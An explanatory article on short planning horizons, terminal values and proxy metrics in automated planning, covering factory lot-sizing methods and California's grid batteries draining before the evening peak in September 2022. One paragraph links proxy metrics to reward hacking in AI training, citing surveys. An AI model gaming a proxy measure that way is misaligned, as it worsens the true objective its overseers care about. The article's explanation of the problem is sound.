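# Short-term metrics and long-term goals in automated planning

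## How a short horizon or a narrow metric misleads a planner

Automated planning is the use of software to decide what an organisation should make, buy, store or use over a future period. Factories use it to schedule production, shops to order stock, and owners of grid batteries to decide when to charge and when to sell. The software, called a planner, chooses a sequence of actions by optimising an objective, which is a number computed from the actions and their expected results, such as revenue, cost or the number of late deliveries. Its planning horizon is how far into the future it counts results. Later results affect the plan only if the designer includes them in the objective some other way.

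An organisational aim is the result an organisation wants over the long run, such as lasting profit or reliable supply. It is usually vaguer and longer-term than the planner's objective. Nobody can measure lasting profit when ordering stock, so designers often substitute a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that the planner optimises in place of that aim. A plan can therefore score well and still do harm, because the harm comes after the planning horizon or the metric leaves it out.

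Short horizons and narrow metrics are both old problems in planning. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems*, a bibliography of research on planning horizons, classifies more than 200 papers, most of them on topics such as inventory, production planning and warehousing. The choice of metric got less attention at first. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts usually seemed to adopt the first plausible objective that occurred to them, and warned that calculating with the wrong criteria means answering the wrong questions.

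Many planners use a rolling horizon, which means they plan over a fixed period, carry out the first step, then move the period forward and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, dates the idea to the 1960s and 1970s. Planning again at each step lets the software use new information, but it does not by itself lengthen the horizon.

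### The value of what is left at the end

In general form, a planner with a horizon of T steps solves

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) \; + \; V(s_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step t (the stock on the shelf, the energy in the battery), $a_t$ is the action, and r is the reward for that step, which may be a profit or a negative cost. The last term, V, is the terminal value, which the planner assigns to what is left when its horizon ends. If the designer omits it, V is zero, so a full warehouse on the last day counts for as much as an empty one, and selling a unit at any positive price beats keeping it.

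A shop has 100 units of a product and cannot restock. This week, buyers will take any number at 5 each. Next week, they will take up to 80 at 12 each. A planner with a one-week horizon that places no value on leftover stock (V = 0) sells everything now and earns 500. The best plan sells 20 units now and 80 next week, for 100 + 960 = 1,060. The shortfall of 560 is an end effect, a distortion caused by ignoring what happens after the horizon ends. Selling one of those 80 units now brings in 5 but has an opportunity cost of 12, the amount the shop gives up next week. A rolling horizon doesn't help, because the stock is gone by the time the planner runs again. A similar problem occurred on California's grid in 2022, when batteries discharged before the evening peak.

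Suppose the designer notices the problem and values every leftover unit at 12. Keeping a unit is then always worth more than selling it now, so the planner keeps all 100, earns 960 the following week and ends with 20 unsold. Setting the value of leftover units to zero causes a shortage, while setting it too high causes a surplus.

Assigning the same value to every leftover unit doesn't reliably fix this plan. The planner sells all 100 units if that value is below 5 and keeps them all if it is above 5, while at exactly 5 every split scores the same. The value per unit has to depend on how many are left, with 12 for each of the first 80 and nothing for the rest. This gives a terminal value of V(k) = 12 × min(k, 80) for k leftover units. With that term, a one-week planner sells 20 and keeps 80, as a two-week planner would.

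This holds well beyond the shop. Write V*(s) for the best total reward obtainable from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \left\{ r(s,a) + V^*(s') \right\}$$

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. In words, the best total from here equals the best combination of the next reward and the best total from wherever that step leads. A T-step planner with V = V* is solving this equation unrolled T times, so its first action is optimal whatever T is, even 1. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, set out this argument with a proviso: it is exact only if no constraints apply beyond the horizon.

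Computing V* means solving the long problem that the short horizon was supposed to avoid, so designers approximate it. In chess, for example, Bertsekas describes AlphaZero as searching many moves ahead and then applying a trained evaluator to the position it reaches. The evaluator's score acts as a terminal value. The approximation can be fairly rough, since the steps inside the horizon correct part of its error.

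Hamze and colleagues tested a planner that chose the speed and lane of a simulated heavy truck in motorway traffic, running 100 episodes for each version. With a terminal value of zero (V = 0), a one-step planner crashed in 86% of episodes and never slowed from its target speed before a collision. The one-step planner never crashed when its terminal value came from a neural network trained on simulated driving. The researchers also tried a terminal value from a quick simulation of what would happen next. The simulation's estimates of the gaps between vehicles were too optimistic, and the truck crashed in 39% or 43% of episodes, depending on how far ahead the simulation ran.

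Adding a second step of lookahead also stopped the planner with V = 0 from crashing, so a longer horizon can partly substitute for a better terminal value. But on the researchers' cost scale, where most of the cost came from unsafe gaps, a three-step planner with the learned value scored 329 per step, compared with 754 for a five-step planner without it.

The value assigned to leftover stock can mislead a planner in much the same way. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) describes a small simulated electronics factory with demand for four monitors in each of ten periods. The factory could buy no chips in periods 3 to 6, and the planners were told this in period 1. Two rolling planners differed only in the value they assigned to leftover stock. The one that valued it at 1.01 times its replacement cost bought too few chips before the stoppage, delivered 28 of 40 monitors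 on time, and made a profit of 1,131. The one that valued it at 1.20 times delivered all 40 and made 1,732, but spent 96 on materials. A planner that looked ahead to the final period spent only 56 and made 1,766. Both rolling planners applied the valuation only up to the quantity they expected the factory to use, a limit that serves the same purpose as the 80 in the shop's formula.

The shortage cost this factory far more than the surplus did, but the costs are invented, and at another factory the surplus could cost more. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the settings. The storage charge was about 0.45% of replacement cost per period. At 0.2% or less, the planner with the lower valuation also delivered all 40 monitors, presumably because a 1% premium was then enough to cover the cost of holding the chips. In one planning problem from the 0.2% run, cutting the multiplier from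 1.01 to 1.00 changed the planner's choice from buying 176 chips to buying 32.

### Discounting

Many objectives also multiply the reward at step t by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The terminal value is then multiplied by $\gamma^T$, and V* must use the same γ for the exactness argument to hold. Hamze and colleagues discount because predictions further ahead rest on weaker evidence. Discounting also shortens the effective horizon without changing T. A common rule, which appears in *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with inaccurate models, sets this horizon at 1/(1 − γ), which gives 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. If the shop's planner used a weekly γ of 0.4, next week's 12 would count as 4.8, and even a two-week plan would sell everything at 5.

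The effect can set in abruptly. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), an agent designed to gather information before acting beat a simpler one by 7 and 22 percentage points on two tasks when the discount factor γ was 0.99, but had no advantage on either when γ was 0.95. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) treats the discount rate for energy system investments as a value-laden choice because it determines how much the later years matter.

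### Why firms plan over short horizons anyway

When a good terminal value is hard to find, a planner can use a longer horizon instead. *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* (Fisher et al., 2001) gives two reasons why managers who decide the size of production batches don't do this: forecasts get rapidly worse further into the future, and longer horizons require more computation.

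A planner on a rolling horizon carries out only the first action of each plan, so its horizon only has to be long enough to get that action right. *Optimising for the long game* gives the operations research term for this length, the decision horizon. In the shop example it is two weeks, and adding a third week with no stock and no buyers would not change the first action.

A longer planning horizon than necessary is merely wasteful when forecasts are perfect, but de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* that it can lose money when they are imperfect. They simulated batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, varied the forecast error, and searched for the most profitable horizon. The figures below are for prices modelled on Estonia's day-ahead market. An error level of 1 roughly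 matches real day-ahead forecasts, and level 10 has ten times the spread.

| Time for a full discharge | Best horizon, error level 0.1 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 hours | 26 hours | 19 hours | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| 24 hours | 28 hours | 15 hours | 9 hours | 6 hours |

A fast battery needs little foresight because it can fill and empty within a few hours. Slow storage needs more, so bad forecasts affect it more. Some of the longest horizons in the study earned barely more than much shorter ones, so the exact hours deserve little weight, but the downward trend appears for every type of battery. The planner's objective counted only purchases and sales within the window and gave no value to energy left in storage at the end. Part of the benefit of a longer horizon may have come from moving that end point further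 away.

Planners that learn their own model of the world face the same trade-off. Small errors in each prediction carry into the next and grow. Because an optimiser searches for high scores, it may also pick plans that score well only because the model is wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to plans that could never succeed in reality. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only a planner's horizon on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's normal setting of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

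### Five causes that look alike from outside

A short horizon may be why the shop sells 100 units in the first week and then turns away 80 buyers willing to pay 12 each. If it is the cause, a two-week horizon or a correct terminal value will change the plan to selling 20 units now and 80 later.

A planner that counts both weeks can still choose badly if its scope is too narrow. If it belongs to the warehouse and minimises storage charges, while the revenue is credited to the sales department, its best plan is to empty the shelves at once. A longer horizon only adds more storage charges to avoid. Operations researchers call this sub-optimisation, an improvement to one part of an organisation that need not improve the whole. The remedy is to include the other department's gains and losses in the objective. Wodecki and colleagues connected purchasing, production, storage and cash in their simulator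 to show the costs that a locally attractive decision caused elsewhere.

A proxy metric can also lead a planner to empty the shelf too early, even when the plan includes every department. If the planner maximises units sold, selling 100 now scores the same as selling 20 now and 80 later, although the first plan earns 500 and the second 1,060. In the simulated factory, two planners each delivered 40 out of 40 monitors, so they had the same delivery score even though one had bought too much material. Cash in hand can mislead a planner too. When Wodecki and colleagues delayed one assembly job by a period, final cash fell by 208 but profit fell by only 8, because the customer's payment of 200 arrived after the final cash count.

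Research on AI training discusses this problem as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats a definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which it occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy makes the expected result worse by the true objective. The survey connects this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts a classification by Pan and colleagues (2022) that counts an error of scope as one kind of faulty proxy. The categories overlap, but separating them is useful because a planner with too narrow a scope needs more of the organisation's accounts, while one with a poor proxy needs a different measure.

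A planner with a sound objective can still choose badly if its forecast is wrong. Suppose the shop's planner counted profit over both weeks but forecast next week's price at 4. Selling everything at 5 was then the best plan under that forecast, and the right repair would be to correct the forecast rather than adjust V or T. In the factory, earlier information alone made a large difference. When news of the chip stoppage came only as the stoppage began, the planner that looked through to the final period delivered 24 monitors and earned 919. With notice from period 1, the same planner with the same objective delivered 40 and earned 1,766.

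Finally, the decision rule may be erratic, so that the same circumstances lead to different actions. Wodecki and colleagues gave control of a larger simulated factory to a group of agents, which are large language models that act repeatedly towards a goal. One agent proposed a plan, another reviewed purchasing and a third revised the decisions. The researchers ran the group twice for 52 periods, with the same disruptions and the same rules about what information it received. One run made a profit of 203,627 and the other lost 7,945. A conventional rolling planner earned 179,459 in the same world, so whether the agents appeared better or far worse than it depended on which run was used. Two runs are too few to estimate the spread, but the difference between them makes repeating the run a sensible check before changing the objective.

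## Factory batch planning and the stock left at the end

A factory that makes several products on one machine has to stop and reset the machine before each batch. The setup costs the same for ten units as for a thousand, so a large batch spreads that cost over more units. But it also fills the warehouse with goods that customers will not want for weeks. The lot-sizing problem is to decide when and how much to produce to meet all demand on time at the lowest total setup and holding cost.

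If demand never changes, a formula gives the answer. With demand of D units a week, a setup cost of K and a holding cost of h per unit per week, the cheapest batch is the economic order quantity:

$$Q^* = \sqrt{\frac{2KD}{h}}$$

The formula assumes that demand continues forever, so it has no horizon and no end effect. Most factories face varying demand and plan a limited number of weeks at a time.

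### The Wagner-Whitin method

Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin published the standard method for planning batches when demand varies in *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model* (1958). It finds the cheapest plan for a fixed number of periods when the planner knows the demand in each. Wagner wrote in *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"* (2004) that the method works because some cheapest plan never carries stock into a period with a setup. If units remain when a new batch begins, the factory has paid to store them unnecessarily, because it could have made them in the new batch without another setup.

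Each batch therefore covers the demand of a whole number of weeks. Kian, Berk and colleagues (2020) point out in *The effect of economies-of-scale on the performance of lot-sizing heuristics* that this isn't always true when large batches cost more per unit, for example because they need overtime.

Write $f_t$ for the lowest cost from week t to the end of a T-week horizon, starting with no stock. The method computes

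$$f_t = \min_{t < s \le T+1} \left\{ C_{t,s} + f_s \right\}, \qquad f_{T+1} = 0$$

where $C_{t,s}$ is the setup and holding cost of a batch made in week t that lasts until the end of week s − 1. It starts with the last week and works back to the first. Olthuis (2014), in *Mitigating end-effects in Production Scheduling*, gives the saving in work: the number of possible plans doubles with every extra week, while the number of batches to compare grows only with the square of the horizon. For 20 weeks that means 210 batches instead of 524,288 plans.

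The condition $f_{T+1} = 0$ sets the terminal value to zero. A unit left over after week T adds to the holding cost and saves nothing in the plan, so the cheapest plan ends with an empty warehouse. Quantity discounts are an exception. *Critical-state algorithms for lot sizing with all-units discounts and variable inventory bounds* (2026) gives an example in which a buyer needs one unit at a price of 10, but the price falls to 1 each for orders of four or more. The cheapest plan is to buy four for a total of 4 and end with three units in stock.

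### Why a two-week planner makes batches that are too small

Suppose customers take 10 units a week, a setup costs 100, and the factory pays 1 for every unit in stock at the end of a week. A planner with a two-week horizon starts with no stock. Making 10 now and 10 next week would cost 200 for two setups. Making 20 now costs 100 for the setup and 10 for storing next week's units, so the planner makes 20. In week 2 it plans again and puts off the next batch because it has enough stock for that week. In week 3 the stock is gone and it makes 20 again. The factory pays 110 every two weeks, or 55 a week.

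Making 40 every fourth week costs 100 for the setup and 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 for storage. That is 160 over four weeks, or 40 a week. Making 50 every fifth week also costs an average of 40 a week, and no other batch size has a lower average. The short horizon raises the factory's costs by more than a third, even though demand never changes and the forecast is perfect.

The better batch looks worse within the two-week horizon. Making 40 units costs 100 + 30 + 20 = 150, while making 20 costs 110. The larger batch therefore costs 40 more and leaves 20 units in stock, to which the planner assigns no value. It will choose the larger batch only if its objective values those leftover units at more than 40 in total.

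To find their true worth, compare two factories at the start of week 3, one with 20 units in stock and one with none, and suppose that both plan well from then on. The factory with no stock pays 40 a week, or 40N over the next N weeks. The factory with 20 units needs no setup for two weeks. It pays 10 to hold the second week's units at the end of week 3, and nothing at the end of week 4. It then has an empty warehouse and N − 2 weeks to go, at 40 a week. The difference is

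$$40N - \left[\,10 + 40(N-2)\,\right] = 80 - 10 = 70$$

This is exact once N reaches 14, because any period of 12 weeks or more divides into runs of four or five weeks, each costing 40 a week. With a credit of 70, the score for making 40 is 150 − 70 = 80 over the two weeks. This matches the long-run cost of 40 a week and is lower than the 110 for making 20.

By the same reasoning, 10 leftover units are worth 40, 30 are worth 90 and 40 are worth 100. Each further week's supply delays the next setup by a week, which is worth 40, but the factory has to store that supply a week longer than the previous week's. As with the shop's stock, no single price per unit would fit these values.

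Lengthening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. With a four-week horizon the planner makes 40, as it should. With six weeks it makes all 60 at once, because one large batch costs 250 and two batches of 30 cost 260. The six-week plan therefore costs 41.67 a week, more than the four-week plan. Van den Heuvel and Wagelmans (2002) found the same effect in tests reported in *A Note on Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling*. With constant demand and a best batch of four periods' supply, a four-period horizon gave the lowest possible cost, a five-period horizon cost 2.86% more, and a six-period horizon cost 4.76% more. Even at 19 periods the excess was 4.57%, though this depended on how the program broke ties between equally cheap plans.

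### A formula for the value of leftover stock

Fisher, Ramdas and Zheng kept the short horizon and changed the objective. Their method in *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* adds a terminal value for the stock I that remains at the end:

$$V(I) = K - \frac{h}{2D}\,(Q^* - I)^2$$

Olthuis derives the formula by the same steps that gave 70 above. The leftover units last I/D weeks, so they save that many weeks of the lowest average cost, $\sqrt{2KDh}$. Storing them while they run down costs $hI^2/2D$. Subtracting this storage cost from the saving and rearranging gives the formula. In the example, Q* is 44.7 and V(20) is 69.4. This differs slightly from 70 because in the formula stock runs down continuously, while the factory in the example pays for storage only at the end of each week.

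For the period beyond its horizon, the planner needs only the demand rate D, not a forecast for each week.

Fisher and colleagues tested the method against Wagner-Whitin and the Silver-Meal heuristic, a simple rule that extends a batch by one period at a time until the average cost per period starts to rise. They reported that, with few exceptions, it did significantly better than both at modest to long horizons. Van den Heuvel and Wagelmans repeated the tests and added a fourth method, which fills in expected demand for every period after the short horizon and then runs Wagner-Whitin on the known and expected demand together. Each test covered 300 periods of random demand averaging 100, with a setup cost of 800 and a holding cost of 1. The figures below are percentages above the cost of the cheapest possible plan for the 300 periods.

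| Demand | Horizon (periods) | Wagner-Whitin | Silver-Meal | Ending-stock valuation | Extended Wagner-Whitin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady average | 2 | 31.59 | 31.59 | 18.25 | 20.82 |
| Steady average | 3 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 18.13 | 15.04 |
| Steady average | 6 | 5.14 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| Steady average | 10 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Seasonal | 2 | 34.98 | 34.98 | 15.89 | 15.29 |
| Seasonal | 3 | 9.93 | 9.93 | 17.17 | 6.51 |
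| Seasonal | 6 | 1.97 | 2.32 | 1.61 | 0.25 |
| Seasonal | 10 | 1.04 | 3.25 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

The steady rows use a standard deviation of 22. In the seasonal rows, average demand ranges from 40 to 160 over a 12-period cycle.

At a horizon of three periods, the valuation does much worse than plain Wagner-Whitin. Olthuis replicated this result and traces it to leftovers that are slightly too small. The best batch covers four periods, so a three-period plan aims to end with 100 units, about one period's demand. If demand in the fourth period is higher than that, the factory has to set up again anyway, and storing the 100 units has not postponed a setup. The same problem occurs in the example above if the planner can make any quantity. The formula leads it to make 44.7 units, and the last 4.7 are stored for four weeks without covering demand in the fifth.

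### The Rotterdam critique

The replication broadly confirmed that the valuation beats Wagner-Whitin at longer horizons, but van den Heuvel and Wagelmans disputed the reason. The valuation uses an accurate figure for demand after the horizon, while the two older methods use no information about that period. Giving Wagner-Whitin the same information closed most of the gap. The valuation kept a small lead overall when average demand was steady, but the extended Wagner-Whitin usually won when demand was strongly seasonal or had a trend. This is because it uses the expected demand for each later period, whereas the valuation uses one rate for all of them. The published version, *A comparison of methods for lot-sizing in a rolling horizon environment* (2005), concludes that other methods can use the information just as effectively.

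The reasoning behind the valuation formula still holds after the critique, and 69.4 remains a good estimate of 70, but the practical advice changes. A factory with a usable forecast for the following months can add those months to the plan, which takes little computing time. The valuation makes more sense for a factory that knows little beyond roughly how much it sells in an average week.

The estimate of average demand can also be wrong. Olthuis reran the valuation with demand rates 10% and 20% too low or too high. These errors made little difference at horizons of five periods or more. At four periods, with a standard deviation of 10, a rate 20% too low raised the excess cost from 0.7% to 10%, while a rate 20% too high lowered it to 0.6%. With the low rate, the formula added about 38 units to a batch that already covered four periods, which was too few to supply a fifth.

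A third accounting method, from Stadtler's *Improved Rolling Schedules for the Dynamic Single-Level Lot-Sizing Problem*, charges the plan only for the part of a batch's cost that falls inside the horizon. In the example, a batch of 40 costs 160 and lasts four weeks, so a two-week plan is charged half, or 80, which is the same score as 150 less a credit of 70. In Olthuis's tests, this method and the valuation gave almost identical results when average demand was steady. His version also needed demand estimates for up to one production cycle past the horizon.

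### Seasonal targets and minimum stock

A plan can also include a rule about where it must end. If a heater factory plans three months at a time and its plan ends in September with an empty warehouse, it will have to make all its winter stock in winter, probably on overtime. In *Horizon Effects in Aggregate Production Planning with Seasonal Demand*, McClain and Thomas (1977) took the end point of the short plan from a model in which the same seasonal year repeats forever. The repeating model shows what state a well-run factory should be in at each time of year, and the short plan must end in the state for that date. In their simulations, which used random demand, these ending conditions improved decisions across a variety of costs and horizon lengths. The method relies on next year's season resembling this year's, so it would mislead a factory whose product is going out of fashion.

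Chemical plants often use a simpler rule, a minimum stock of each product at the end of the schedule. In *Terminal Constraints for Single-Stage Multi-Product Scheduling Problems*, Dong and Maravelias simulated a plant with one production unit and two products. They planned 12 periods at a time and carried out each plan in full before making the next. Without a rule for the stock left at the end, the first plan ran stock so low that the plant could not meet later demand, and it fell short in 23 of 72 periods. With their rule, it never fell short.

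The usual rule sets a separate minimum for each product, in this case 10 units of the first and 5 of the second. Dong and Maravelias observed that a plant with plenty of one product can afford to run low on the other, because it can give the production unit over to the scarce one. Their rule requires at least 4 units of the first product, at least 3 of the second, and

$$2S_1 + 3S_2 \ge 35$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two stocks. A schedule may therefore end with 4 and 9, which the separate minimums would forbid. In 200 simulations with random demand, replanned every period, the combined rule kept 19.6% less stock on average than the usual one, with almost the same number of shortages.

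A planner using this rule needs the rate of demand, the batch sizes and the time each batch takes. It doesn't need an estimate of what leftover stock is worth, but the rule guarantees only that the plant can keep supplying its customers, not that it will do so at the lowest cost.

In the two-week example, requiring at least 20 units at the end of each plan would also restore the cheapest schedule. The planner would make 40 units in week 1. In each of the next three weeks it would delay restocking, because units made later in the plan cost less to store, and in week 5 it would make 40 again. But someone has to choose the minimum, and other values can lead to more expensive schedules. With a minimum of 10, the planner makes 30 units every third week, at a cost of 43.33 a week. With a minimum of 40, it makes 60 every sixth week, at 41.67 a week.

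### When looking further ahead cannot change the first batch

Sometimes a planner needs no correction at the end, because nothing after its horizon could change what it should do now. Lot-sizing researchers call a horizon this long a forecast horizon.

Suppose demand is 10 in each of weeks 1 to 4 and 120 in week 5. Storing 120 units for even one week costs more than a setup, so the factory should start a new batch in week 5 whatever happens later. Making goods for week 6 or 7 before then would cost even more in storage. The factory can therefore plan weeks 1 to 4 separately and should make 40 now. In this case, it is correct to end week 4 with an empty warehouse. Wagner and Whitin proved in 1958 that, more generally, if the cheapest plan for the periods considered so far starts a batch in the last of them, demand in later periods cannot change the plan for the earlier ones.

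Their result assumes that the factory has no reason to stock up ahead of a rise in production costs. In *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure*, Federgruen and Tzur removed that assumption and measured how far ahead a planner has to look. They generated 435 problems in which demand and costs varied from period to period. Their main set had 25 groups of 15 problems, and in 20 of those groups the median forecast horizon contained only two setups, including the one in the first period. In the other five it contained three. Exceptions included one problem that needed 49 periods.

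Forecast horizons were generally shorter when demand and costs varied more. A period with unusually high demand or a cheap setup stands out as the time to start the next batch, and later information is unlikely to change that choice. The two-week example is hard because demand is steady and no week stands out. The effect of variability also helps explain why Wagner-Whitin did better with more random demand at the longer horizons in the Rotterdam tests. Federgruen and Tzur's procedure doesn't cover factories with limited capacity, for which they knew of no exact method.

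Ghate and Smith, in *Optimal Backlogging Over an Infinite Horizon*, obtained a formula for factories that can deliver late at a cost and have no setup costs. Let c be the least it could cost to make one more unit today, p the most it could cost in any later period, σ the least it could cost to store a unit for one period, and γ the discount factor. The forecast horizon is the smallest N for which

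$$c + \sigma\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} \;>\; \gamma^N p$$

The left side is the cost of making a unit now and storing it for N periods, and the right side is the cost of making it when a customer wants it. If c is 10, p is 15, σ is 0.4 and discounting is negligible, the answer is 13 periods. The planner needs demand forecasts for those 13 periods. Its cost forecasts must extend further, by the longest delay for which delivering a unit late could still be cheaper than making it on time. After that, it needs only limits on costs. The formula requires a firm upper limit on p, which a factory working close to capacity may not have.

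A forecast horizon may also not exist. *How long is long enough?* (2024) shows this for energy storage and gives a test for any proposed horizon. The test solves the problem twice, once with the store as empty as possible at the end and once with it as full as possible. If the early decisions leave the same amount in store both times, the horizon is long enough. The two-week factory fails a version of this test, since it makes 20 if it must end with nothing and 40 if it must end with 20. Passing would be weaker evidence for a factory than for a battery, because setup costs make the best batch size jump, and the two extremes could lead to the same early decisions while a case between them led to different ones.

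Kian and colleagues found that forecasting further ahead saved less when setups were cheap or when large batches cost more per unit. Both conditions favour small, frequent batches, which depend less on demand far in the future.

### Plan nervousness

In week 2 of the example, the two-week planner schedules a batch of 10 for week 3, the last week in its horizon. In week 3, the horizon also includes week 4, so the planner makes 20 instead. Demand and costs have not changed, but a supplier who had prepared parts for 10 units now has to find parts for 20. Such changes in the size or timing of planned orders from one plan to the next are called plan nervousness.

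Federgruen and Tzur distinguish two causes of changes to a plan. New data may change the best plan, or the horizon may move forward and add another period to the calculation. Only the second is an end effect, and a sound terminal value can remove it. If the planner in the example valued leftover stock correctly, its week 4 plan would already include a batch of 40 in week 5, and it would make that batch when week 5 came.

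Nervousness matters most in factories that use material requirements planning (MRP), where software works back from the schedule for finished goods to the orders for every component. A change to that schedule can alter orders at every level below it. In 1979, *Less Nervous MRP Systems* reported that factories had made little use of Wagner-Whitin, and that a common explanation was that its plans changed sharply with each new forecast. Kian and colleagues repeat Hopp and Spearman's remark that no commercial MRP package uses the method, and that people prefer an unsolved problem to a solution they don't understand.

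Inderfurth (2024), in *Analytical Planning Stability Research*, considers the costs of unstable plans much harder to value in money than the cost of poor service, which is why most studies report stability as a separate score. One direct cost comes from the emergency setups that frequent replanning can trigger. When demand is only moderately uncertain, it may be cheaper to keep a stable schedule and hold some safety stock.

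In 1986, *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* simulated five ways to reduce nervousness caused by the moving horizon. Extra safety stock was not cost-effective. The two strategies that performed best under most conditions were freezing the schedule for part of the horizon and adding a charge to the objective for each change to the schedule, so that the planner alters an order only when the saving exceeds the charge. Forecasting beyond the horizon, which had closed most of the cost gap in the Rotterdam tests, was also tested but was not among the top two.

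The ordering rule also affects how much plans change. Inderfurth reviews mathematical results for three common rules, scoring each by how often a planned setup remains in the next plan. A rule that orders at fixed intervals scores 100%, because the dates never change. A rule that orders a fixed batch whenever stock falls below a set point scores as low as 87% when demand varies little and 57% when it varies a lot. A rule that refills stock to a set level scores as low as 61% and 45% under the same conditions. The fixed-interval rule is less flexible, however, and often costs more.

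A factory's workload partly determines how much of its schedule to freeze. *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (2024) found in simulations that flexibility helps a lightly loaded factory, while a heavily loaded one has to fix its production quantities for more periods ahead to keep the plan stable.

Freezing a schedule leaves the end effect uncorrected and can commit the factory to decisions distorted by it. A factory that commits to four weeks of production at a time needs a horizon long enough to settle production for all four weeks, not only the first batch. Federgruen and Tzur's method can search for a forecast horizon that covers the whole committed period. When it finds none, they propose choosing the schedule with the smallest upper limit on how much the commitment could cost, whatever later demand turns out to be.

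## California's grid batteries: energy used before the evening peak

Most large batteries on California's grid can run at full power for about four hours. Owners usually charge them around midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sell the energy in the evening, when demand is still high and the sun has gone. A factory that ends its plan with an empty warehouse can make more goods the following week, but a battery that is empty at 7 pm can recharge only from a grid that may have no power to spare.

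The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses two planners to schedule batteries alongside power plants. The day-ahead market takes bids for the next day and finds the cheapest schedule for all 24 hours together. Because one calculation covers the afternoon and the evening, it automatically accounts for the opportunity cost of stored energy. The real-time market then adjusts the schedule as conditions change, using a rolling horizon. One set of runs covers about the next two hours, and another, which produces the final five-minute instructions, covers about the next hour.

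The day-ahead planner therefore covers the evening peak but relies on older forecasts. The real-time planner uses newer information, but at 2 pm its horizon ends before the peak. In *Opinion on Order 831 Rules for Bidding above the Soft Offer Cap*, Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2024), outside experts who advise CAISO as its Market Surveillance Committee, wrote that this horizon is too short for the software to calculate the later value of stored energy, so it can systematically undervalue that energy and use it too soon.

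In real time, the owner's bid has to serve as the terminal value. If an owner bids $400 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the software normally leaves the battery alone until the price reaches $400. The owner has to forecast evening prices to choose the bid. In an example from the committee, the owner bids too low, at $200. At 2 pm the software uses the battery instead of a gas plant that costs $225. If the battery is then empty at the evening peak, CAISO may have to pay customers $950 per MWh to use less electricity. In that case, running the gas plant at 2 pm and saving the battery for the evening would have cost $725 per MWh less.

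### 6 September 2022

On 6 September 2022, during a long heat wave, demand on CAISO's grid reached a record 52,061 megawatts (MW). Bushnell and colleagues reconstructed the afternoon from public data. The batteries were supplying little power at 1:15 pm, but their output began to climb at 1:30 and passed 1,000 MW before prices in the areas of the two largest utilities reached $1,000 per MWh. Between 3 and 4 pm, the batteries supplied 1,500 MW or more when they could have been charging.

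According to the committee, the operators first intervened at about 3:30 pm. Battery output fell from 3:45 and was around zero by 5 pm, but the batteries had already discharged much of their energy. Early in the evening they held two or three thousand MWh less in total than at the same time on 5 or 7 September, a difference of roughly an hour of full output. They could deliver about 2,500 MW when charged, but delivered much less for much of the time between 5:45 and 9 pm.

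Grid operators have to keep spare capacity ready in case a power plant or a line fails. CAISO could not meet this requirement with the supply it had left, so it prepared to disconnect up to 800 MW of customer load. It could then count that load as reserve and use some of its reserve generation to serve customers. CAISO's report on the month describes this as the last step before rolling blackouts. CAISO did not order any blackouts that evening.

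### What set off the early discharge

The real-time software had the same short horizon on 5 September, yet the batteries kept their charge that day because prices did not jump in the early afternoon. The short horizon left the grid vulnerable to early discharge, and the price jump on 6 September triggered it.

Falling imports are the most likely trigger of the drain. CAISO trades power with neighbouring grids through a shared real-time market. Between 12:10 and 2:50 pm, the transfers in its five-minute schedule fell from 2,672 MW to 912 MW. For most of that time, limits on transmission lines kept cheaper power in the desert Southwest from reaching California. At 2:50, the 15-minute schedule still had 3,323 MW of transfers, about 2,400 MW more than the five-minute schedule. Bushnell and colleagues think this mismatch probably contributed to the drain, but they could not establish why the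 software used the batteries so heavily, and they say owners had no way to forecast it.

Owners who noticed could do little about it. Each real-time bid covers a whole hour and is due 75 minutes before that hour starts. An owner who saw the 1:30 jump and raised a bid by 1:45 could change what the battery did from 3 pm. An owner who waited to see whether the jump would last had until 2:45 to submit a new bid for the hour starting at 4 pm, after the heaviest discharge. The committee considers this delay the main problem that afternoon.

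Price caps mattered less, although they received more attention in the policy debate. Bids normally cannot exceed $1,000 per MWh. A federal rule lets the limit rise to $2,000 in extreme conditions, but under CAISO's rules batteries in effect stayed at $1,000. The software could then drain a battery at $1,000 to avoid using emergency demand reductions priced at $1,900, even if operators had activated those reductions to save the batteries' energy. On 6 September, however, only a few hundred megawatts of batteries were bidding at the cap. Most had bid far below it, so a higher cap would not have changed their bids. In 2024 CAISO proposed letting batteries bid higher on days with extreme conditions, and the committee supported the change.

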